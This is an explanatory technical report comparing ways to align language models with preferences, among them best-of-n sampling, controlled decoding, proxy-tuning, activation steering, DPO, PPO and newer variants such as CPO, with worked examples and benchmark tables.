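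The approximation holds when each possible answer is unlikely, which is usually true of long answers. At $n = 16$, an answer that outscores 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely as before, while an average one becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The approximate formula is the RLHF optimum for a reward of $\log F(y)$ and a $\beta$ of $1/(n-1)$. Unlike the reward in ordinary RLHF, $F$ depends only on how the answers rank. If the reward model gives one answer an absurdly high score, RLHF will strongly favour it, whereas best-of-n treats it like any other top-ranked answer.

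The same formula gives the distance from the reference model. The log ratio between the two distributions is $\log n + (n-1)\log F(y)$, and $\log F(y)$ averages $-1/n$ over the winning answers, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 5.93 at $n = 1{,}024$ (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression is an upper bound, though many papers treated it as exact. It overstates the distance when the same answer is likely to come up more than once. In the two-answer example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.36, while the bound is 0.64. Even with unlimited samples, the true value could not exceed 1.61, the divergence of a model that always gives the better answer.

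Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single reference answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time when the reward model scores both. That limit is 94% at $n = 16$ and 97% at $n = 32$, so extra samples soon add little. People's preferences don't always match the reward model's scores, and their preference for the chosen answers can be much weaker.

### A rival to RLHF and a test of it

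Best-of-n competes with RLHF because its target distribution is nearly the same and it needs no further training. In AlpacaFarm, it came within 4.4 points of PPO's human win rate. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which it beat reinforcement learning on win rate at the same KL divergence.

Best-of-n sampling is also a useful check on an RLHF run, since both methods use the same reward model. If PPO does worse than best-of-16, the reward model contained useful information that PPO didn't use. If people judge neither method to be better than SFT, the reward model is the more likely problem. Optimizing too hard with either method can also exploit the reward model's mistakes.

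Like PPO, best-of-n requires someone to collect preference comparisons and train a reward model on them. A tie between the two methods is therefore an argument for skipping only the reinforcement learning.

The saving on training also disappears with use, since every query requires generating $n$ answers and scoring each one with the reward model. InstructGPT's whole PPO run sampled 256,000 answers. Best-of-16 generates that many in 16,000 queries, which a popular assistant receives very quickly. Users also have to wait until the system has generated and scored all the answers before they see anything. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model produces. If a good answer has a probability of one in ten thousand, best-of-16 will find it in about 0.16% of cases.

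### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can generate the extra samples once, during training, and then serve a model that gives similar answers in a single attempt. The simplest way is SFT on the best samples. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that this used data inefficiently and improved the model only marginally. AlpacaFarm's expert iteration also fell short of best-of-n. The BoNBoN method therefore trains on the worst of the $n$ samples as well as the best.

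Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, instead minimise the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-n distribution. With the approximate formula above, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}\big) \approx \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \log n$$

Minimising this amounts to ordinary RLHF with a reward based on rank. In tests on summarisation and on controlling properties of the text, best-of-n did best. The model trained to imitate it came closest, and beat models trained with the usual RLHF objective while needing only one sample per answer. *BOND* (2024) also aims to match the best-of-n distribution. Such training removes the extra computation at run time, but it turns the method into another form of preference training.

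*Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) keeps best-of-n at run time and trains the model so that the best of its attempts will be good. On competition maths with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, this gave better best-of-n accuracy than SFT on the best of 16 samples.

### Guiding the answer as the model writes it

Best-of-n wastes work on answers that go wrong early. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a second model, called a prefix scorer, to judge unfinished answers. Its score $V(x, y_{\le t})$ estimates the reward that the answer will get on average if the base model completes it from token $t$ onwards. At each step the system samples the next token from

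$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{\le t})}$$

This is the RLHF optimum applied to one token at a time, with $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$. If the two answers in the earlier example were two possible next tokens, $\lambda = 2$ would raise the better one's probability from 0.20 to the same 0.65.

The scorer can learn from complete answers by the base model, with the final reward as the target for every prefix. Alternatively, it can learn to match its own average prediction one token later, so that the true reward is used only at the last token. Mudgal and colleagues use the second approach in their method. They also tried coarser guidance, in which the model writes $K$ short continuations, the scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. This applies best-of-n to blocks of text, and users can start reading after the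 first block.

Tests on a small Google model compared guiding single tokens with guiding blocks of tokens. When the reward was simply the length of the answer, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as best-of-50. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, a harder goal, guiding single tokens helped little. Guiding blocks gave a much higher win rate than PPO at a similar KL divergence, though best-of-n still did better.

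A likely reason is that the scorer was weak. Even on finished answers, it agreed with the human choice in only 63% of pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model and 50% for guessing. Mudgal and colleagues blame noisy training data. Judging an unfinished answer is presumably harder still, and an error in the score affects the rest of the answer.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result for blocks when answers are judged by the goal, out of several, on which they do worst. Choosing among 4 blocks of 16 tokens gave a higher reward by this measure than best-of-16. But repeated selection can take the model further from its starting point. One choice among 4 moves it at most 0.64 nats, so the 16 choices in a 256-token answer could move it up to 10.2 nats, against at most 1.84 for best-of-16. Mudgal and colleagues kept their own comparisons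 below 10 nats because models beyond that show clear signs of overfitting to the reward, so a higher reward at that distance may not mean a better answer.

Guided decoding needs a reward model and a scorer trained on that model's ratings, so it uses at least as much of preference training as best-of-n does. Each answer requires one call to the scorer per token, or $K$ times as much generation when the method works in blocks, but the developer can change the goal without retraining. When guidance towards helpfulness made the answers longer, Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty at run time, which kept the length steady but lowered the win rate. Their scorer also worked with larger base models than the one it was trained on, whereas PPO would have needed a new training run for each.

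### Adding a small model's tuning to a large one

Some methods use a tuned model in place of a reward model. Suppose a developer has a large base model and two versions of a small one, before and after tuning. Proxy-tuning, which Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, measures how tuning changed the small model's prediction for each token and makes the same change to the large model's prediction:

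$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \operatorname{softmax}\big[s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, base}}\big]$$

Each $s$ is a model's list of logits, the raw scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the formula multiplies the large model's probability for a token by the ratio of the small models' probabilities.

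*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives the same formula from the theory of RLHF and calls the method emulated fine-tuning. As in Swamy and colleagues' argument, every tuned model implies a reward, and the formula applies the reward implied by the small tuned model to the large base model. The result is approximate because the formula normalises probabilities at every token instead of over whole answers.

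They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The probabilities below are invented for this report. The large base model can identify the right city but tends to give the year instead. The small tuned model tends to answer with a city, as the user wants, but can't identify the right one.

| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small tuned | Ratio of small models | Combined |
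|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Paris | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.88 |
| A wrong city | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.10 |

The answer takes its form from the small models and its fact from the large one. None of the three models alone would have given "Paris" a probability above one half.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, with the 7-billion-parameter base and chat models as the small pair.

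| Test | 70B base | 7B chat | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate (%) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (%) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" reports that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and its chat version, and 91% for the 13B model. These figures make the method look better than it is because the base models start so low. The 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the 70B gap. For a developer who already has that small model, a more useful measure is how much of the improvement from the 7B to the 70B chat model proxy-tuning delivers. It delivered about 70% on AlpacaFarm, but only 31% on GSM8K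 and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

On open questions from TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned model's answers were true more often than the 70B chat model's (92.3% against 85.8%) but informative slightly less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the weights unchanged may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

Mitchell and colleagues used the stricter starting point, comparing the combined model with the small and large tuned models from three families, Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon. On average, it recovered nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy but less of the gain in helpfulness, which depended more on tuning a large model. GPT-4 judged both qualities, but in a check of 100 answers it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether there was a factual error. The researchers sided with GPT-4 in most of the disagreements they examined.

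Maths and code remain weak points. When Liu and colleagues tuned the small model on maths problems, the proxy-tuned 70B model scored 53.9% on GSM8K. A 70B model tuned directly on the same problems scored 67.9%. For programming, they used a specialised 7B model that solved 68.9% of the problems in one test by itself. Combining it with the 70B base model raised this only to 70.7%, and combining it with the 13B base model lowered it to 65.7%. The directly tuned 70B model solved 89.2%.

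Proxy-tuning changed the most probable token only 17% of the time on AlpacaFarm, mostly near the start of an answer. That resembles Lin and colleagues' finding about tuned and untuned models. But when Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to only the first few tokens, it had limited effect, because the base model still tended to repeat itself endlessly.

The small chat model had been through SFT and RLHF, so proxy-tuning Llama 2 relies on a complete preference-training pipeline and only avoids running it on the large model. Not every pair involves preferences directly, since the tuned models in Mitchell and colleagues' Llama 1 and Falcon pairs had only SFT, though on people's conversations with chatbots.

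All three models must run for every token. Running them one after another took about 1.5 times as long as running the chat version of the 70B model, and about 2.4 times as long for the 13B model. Mitchell and colleagues made their version up to 2.5 times faster by having the small tuned model write several tokens ahead and the other two check them together.

The method also needs access to the large model's logits, which commercial providers may not offer, and in its original form it requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the vocabulary requirement by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. When a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models guided Llama 3.1 8B, the combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the tuned OLMo 2 model.

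### Activation steering

Activation steering acts inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Steering adds a fixed vector $w$ to the activations $h$ in one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w, \qquad w = \operatorname{mean}(h^{+}) - \operatorname{mean}(h^{-})$$

The second formula is the simplest way to find a vector. A developer collects texts that show the desired property and texts that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group ($h^-$) from those of the first ($h^+$). The strength $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is applied. Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

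*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. The task was to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. Methods that needed training got up to 144 examples per concept. An LLM judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model.

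| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full SFT (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (steering with a trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

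Prompting did best, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. Steering with a trained vector came fairly close to fine-tuning, but the two better-known kinds of steering did badly. Increasing the steering strength $\alpha$ didn't solve the problem, because it always made the model worse at following the request.

But AxBench is weak evidence about whether steering could replace RLHF. It measures whether a model can work a topic into its answers, only a small part of what preference training is for. The Gemma models had also already been tuned to follow instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that this gives prompting an unfair advantage. As with prompts, testing whether steering could replace instruction tuning would require a base model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another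 or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning.

Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor descriptions of what each feature does. They matched features to topics using users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering then did almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so the result applies to concepts for which the autoencoder has a good feature.

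*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) suggests that steering had lagged behind because ordinary steering is equally strong at every token, whereas a prompt changes the activations by different amounts at different tokens. Its method learns from successful prompts how strongly to steer at each token. It outperformed earlier steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on making a model adopt a persona.

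Adding a vector takes almost no computation per answer, so steering needs the least compute to run of these methods. The earlier training it relies on varies by model. The steered Gemma models could answer requests because Google had tuned them, and a method that copies the effect of prompts also needs a model that responds well to prompts. On IFEval's exact instructions, prompting still did better than even the token-by-token method. *Steer Like the LLM* attributes this to the method's use of a single direction, which can't represent the more complex instructions.

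## Does preference training need reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n and guided decoding use a reward model without reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither and trains the language model on preference pairs with a single loss. DPO tied with PPO in AlpacaFarm's simulation, and the Allen Institute uses it for the preference stage of its open pipelines. If DPO matches PPO more widely, the benefit of RLHF comes from the preference comparisons, and developers can skip reinforcement learning, the most laborious part of the pipeline.

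### From the RLHF optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Solved for the reward, as in Swamy and colleagues' argument, it contains a term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that nobody can compute. But the term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model takes the difference between their rewards:

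$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Any model $\pi_\theta$ therefore has an implicit reward, $\hat r = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Let $\hat r_w$ be its value for the winning answer and $\hat r_l$ its value for the losing one. Putting them into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

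$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big]$$

The two-answer example, where $\beta$ was 0.5 and the rewards differed by 1, confirms the result. RLHF raised the better answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.649, a log-ratio of 1.18, and lowered the worse one's from 0.80 to 0.351, a log-ratio of −0.82. The log-ratios differ by 2.00, and multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives the reward gap of 1.

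DPO does this calculation in reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means 73% of labels favour the better answer. With those labels, the average DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, so the model again gives the better answer a probability of 0.65. DPO needs no reward model and generates no answers during training.

The gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, so pairs that the model ranks wrongly have more influence on training. At the start, the model equals the reference, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.27 when the winner's reward is 1 higher than the loser's, and rises to 0.73 when it is 1 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

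### What DPO saves and what it gives up

OpenAI's PPO kept four models in memory. DPO needs only the model being trained and a frozen reference model, and developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance. DPO also avoids generating text during training, which is usually the slow part of PPO, and has fewer settings to tune.

One loss is that the model never trains on its own current answers. Another is the reward model, which a developer could otherwise reuse for best-of-n, filtering data, or training on unlabelled prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that running PPO with a 70-billion-parameter reward model on GSM8K's training questions, without the answers, raised the language model's accuracy on the test questions from 46% to 62%. The benefit depended on a strong reward model. One with 13 billion parameters, trained only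 on general preference data, gave worse results on maths prompts than on the prompts it had been trained with.

A DPO model can score responses through its implicit reward, but less accurately than a separate preference model. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that separate preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while language models of the same size trained directly on the pairs peaked at about 70%.

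### Who wins when DPO meets PPO?

Rafailov and colleagues reported the first comparisons of DPO with PPO, all using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one, a small GPT-2 model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and a classifier supplied the exact reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. In that case PPO had the right reward and the same objective as DPO, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation.

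On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The researchers could not properly compare the two methods on dialogue because the public PPO model they tried did no better than its base model. They used best-of-128 as a stand-in for PPO.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, got the opposite result after putting a lot of work into improving PPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. The table shows some of their other results, where "iterated DPO" means repeating DPO on newly written answers.

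| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score, same models | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems, same models | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests, same models | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

APPS and CodeContests are sets of programming problems with tests. PPO's reward on them came from running the code, so these rows are better evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than about learning from preferences. The DPO model that solved nothing on CodeContests had begun to write meaningless code.

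In Xu and colleagues' experiments on APPS, PPO beat DPO only after tuning. With a batch size of 64, PPO solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the SFT model or iterated DPO. Rescaling the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained one to 44.4%. On dialogue, the same changes made little difference, and even the untuned PPO got a higher reward than DPO.

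The gap between DPO and PPO is smallest in the broadest comparison. Ivison and colleagues started from one 13-billion-parameter SFT model and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same preference pairs from each of five datasets. The scores are averages over six kinds of ability, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
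| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average, a statistically significant difference. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. PPO also led when the team repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, by 64.9 to 64.1, although one sentence in the paper reverses the result.

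Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the algorithm. DPO's score varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets, nine times PPO's average lead of 0.7. UltraFeedback's answers have an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Choosing the winner of each pair by the average of the separate scores, rather than by the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0, a gain as large as PPO's average lead.

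For a chat model, DPO on good preference pairs gives most of the benefit of well-run PPO. A developer with limited time would probably gain more by improving the pairs than by switching to PPO. The case for reinforcement learning is much stronger where a program can check the answers.

### The loss, the data and fresh samples

PPO and DPO differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results doesn't show what causes a gap. One possible cause is DPO's loss, whose weakness Xu and colleagues illustrate with an example that has three possible answers and a single comparison, in which answer A was preferred to answer B.

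| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One optimum of the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| RLHF optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between A and B, so it reaches its minimum whenever B has zero probability, regardless of where the rest of the probability goes. In this example, 90% has gone to C, an answer that nobody judged. PPO can't reach this result because its KL penalty applies to everything the model generates, and the reference model never generates C.

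A real language model gives every text some probability, so PPO could also favour C if the reward model badly overrated it, but the penalty makes that harder. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data, while PPO kept such answers unlikely. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, summarises a proof that, to be sure of finding the best policy, DPO needs pairs that cover whatever any policy might write, while online reinforcement learning needs data that covers only what the best policy would write.

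The training data is a second cause, and DPO is sensitive to it. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 2 7B for safety on preference pairs that were quite unlike its SFT data, and only 55.4% of its answers were safe. Further SFT on safe answers from the preference dataset, before DPO, raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised it to 80.8%, and then removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 95.8%. The last step also lowered the helpfulness score from +2.46 to −2.86, so the DPO model in the table above is unhelpful partly because of how the researchers chose its data.

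Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, isolated the effect of fresh samples by keeping the loss fixed. They used IPO, a variant of DPO that pushes the difference in log-ratios towards a set target instead of always rewarding a larger difference. A model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs and judged the results in place of people. Offline training applied the loss to these stored pairs. Online training used the pairs to train a preference model, which then labelled answers newly generated by the language model. At the same KL divergence, online training generally won more often on all four tasks, and its best result was also higher.

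The team then tested possible explanations:

- *Coverage.* They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. The answers and labels were identical to those of the online run, but on three of the four tasks the scores barely improved. On the fourth, based on Chatbot Arena, they came close to the online result.
- *Quality.* They trained offline on pairs written by the finished online model, which were much better answers. The trained model improved only slightly on SFT.
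- *Judging ability.* Offline models were better than online ones at picking the winner in stored pairs, yet wrote worse answers. The online models did slightly worse than chance at this.

The gap also persisted with a loss closer to SFT and with larger models. Offline training did improve when the answer pairs came from a model close to the one being trained. A likely reason is that a model learns most from comparing two answers it might have written itself. Two excellent answers that it would almost never produce provide little information about what it should change.

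These models had only 770 million parameters, and the judge was simulated. But the finding agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' experiments with on-policy training and with the 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues gained by relabelling a model's own summaries. Ivison and colleagues also found that how annotators chose the winners mattered more than how good the answers were.

### Online and iterated DPO

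DPO can train on new preference pairs as well as stored ones. In the online version, the model writes two answers to each prompt, a reward model or another judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss is used to update the weights immediately. In iterated DPO, the developer collects a large batch of new pairs this way, trains on them, makes the resulting model the new reference model and repeats the process.

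Sampling in rounds may be enough, because the samples needn't be perfectly fresh. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data slightly, keeping each pair near its original place in the sequence, performance held up. It fell sharply when they shuffled the data more.

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated DPO on the safety task. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.7% after the second and 99.9% after the third, slightly above PPO. Helpfulness hardly changed and stayed far below PPO's. On general dialogue, iterated DPO came closer to PPO than ordinary DPO had. When GPT-4 compared its answers with PPO's, iterated DPO won 28% of the comparisons and lost 36%.

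Programming was the exception. Iterated DPO scored below the SFT model at all three model sizes, even though the researchers sampled five programs per problem and labelled them by running the tests, which left almost no labelling errors. When none of the five was correct, they used a stored solution as the winner, which may have brought back the problem of unfamiliar answers. DPO can improve programming, though, and raised Olmo 3's programming scores by 6 to 7 points.

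Online DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency because it again needs a judge, usually a reward model, and most of its training time again goes to generating text. It still avoids the value function and PPO's sensitive settings. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, a compromise that needs less computation. It trains on stored pairs but computes a KL penalty on fresh samples, which don't need to be judged. The penalty discourages the model from drifting towards answers like C in the example above.

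### What SimPO, ORPO and KTO remove

Several later methods simplify DPO further. Raheja and Pochhi set out their losses side by side.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) removes the reference model. Instead of a log-ratio, it scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

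Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the winner should lead. Averaging over tokens reduces DPO's incentive to write long answers. Under DPO, raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 1 to the log-ratio of a 100-token answer but 4 to that of a 400-token one, so longer winning answers offer an easy way to lower the loss. Without a reference model, though, the loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, and it loses its link to the RLHF objective.

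ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) removes the reference model and the separate SFT stage, so a developer can apply it to a base model in one run. Its loss adds an ordinary SFT term for the preferred answer to a term that compares the odds of the two answers. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) trains on individual answers, each labeled good or bad, instead of pairs. Its loss function treats good and bad answers differently, following the psychological theory that people feel losses more strongly than gains. This suits a company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, because users rarely see two answers to the same question.

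| Method | Reward model or other judge | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Paired answers | New samples during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Online or iterated DPO | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| KTO | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| SimPO | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| ORPO | no | no | no | yes | no |

SimPO, ORPO and KTO all still need someone to judge which answers are good. In their usual form, they also train on stored answers, as DPO does, so switching between these methods doesn't address the cause that Tang and colleagues isolated.

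### When do DPO and RLHF share an optimum?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation of DPO hides an assumption about the reference model. Let $\delta = \log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. At the RLHF optimum,

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

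In the two-answer example, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is $\log(0.20/0.80) = -1.39$. The reward adds $1/0.5 = 2$, so $\delta^*$ is 0.61 and the better answer becomes the more likely one. If the reference had given that answer a probability of only 0.05, $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ would be −2.94 and $\delta^*$ would be −0.94. The better answer would then have a probability of just 0.28 at the RLHF optimum, because the KL penalty would keep the worse answer more likely.

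According to the paper's main theorem, DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data. Where it is negative, RLHF should stop at 0.28, while DPO keeps raising the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's. Yang and colleagues also note that a model can lower its DPO loss by making the better answer relatively more likely than it was under the reference model, even if the worse answer remains the more likely of the two. The pair's weight in the gradient shrinks as the model improves. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −50 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

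The trap is a real danger, but the sign of $\delta^*$ doesn't seem to decide whether the two optima agree. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign. A reward gap of 1 implies that 73% of labels favour the better answer. With labels in that proportion, the DPO loss in the second example is lowest at 0.28, the same as for RLHF. If every label favours the better answer, as must happen when each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the reward gap implied by the policy widens. DPO then overshoots in the first example too, where the paper's condition holds. A reward model fitted to the same labels would also widen its gap without limit, but the theorem compares DPO with RLHF that uses the true reward instead of a fitted one.

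It is more accurate to say that DPO and RLHF share an optimum when the labels reflect how divided people really are, the pairs cover the answers the model might give, and the model is flexible enough to fit them. The paper's own condition identifies a different but important set of cases, those in which even the correct RLHF optimum favours the answer people like less.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs fell into this category for Llama 3 8B Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because $\delta$ compares the probabilities of two whole answers, which depend heavily on length. An answer with 50 extra tokens can easily be less probable by a factor of $e^{50}$ without the model disfavouring it in any ordinary sense.

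### What is a lead of half a point worth?

To fix this, the paper proposes constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that difficult pairs influence training for longer. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with CPO and nine other methods on one dataset. These are some of the results, with 90% intervals for Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
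|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 14.22 | 13.47 | 19.2 (17.8–20.7) |
| ORPO | 17.00 | 17.29 | 21.7 (20.6–23.0) |
| KTO | 17.72 | 17.40 | 23.1 (22.1–24.2) |
| SimPO | 23.48 | 25.91 | 30.0 (27.3–32.3) |
| DPO | 24.60 | 25.09 | 28.9 (27.2–30.4) |
| CPO | 25.15 | 26.57 | 32.6 (30.7–35.0) |

CPO leads DPO by 0.55 points in raw win rate, or about four of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. A win rate near 25% on that many prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a different set of prompts could easily reverse the order, as could a second training run with another random seed. CPO's 0.66-point lead over SimPO after adjustment for length is no more certain, and the paper gives no confidence interval for either lead.

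The choice of judge matters far more. After OpenAI withdrew the original judge, the researchers scored CPO again with GPT-4.1, and its length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.57 to 33.97. The average answer was also shorter the second time, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. But a change of 7.4 points, over ten times CPO's lead, is a good reason not to compare AlpacaEval results across papers. CPO's margin setting of 0.25 was also the best of the seven that the researchers compared on AlpacaEval itself.

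Other results in the paper support CPO better. On Arena-Hard, CPO leads DPO by 3.7 points and their intervals don't overlap, though CPO's interval does overlap SimPO's. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers, CPO beat DPO by 8 to 12 points. But the condition in the theorem probably doesn't explain all of CPO's advantage, because a simpler fix that treats every negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ as zero scored 10 points below CPO.

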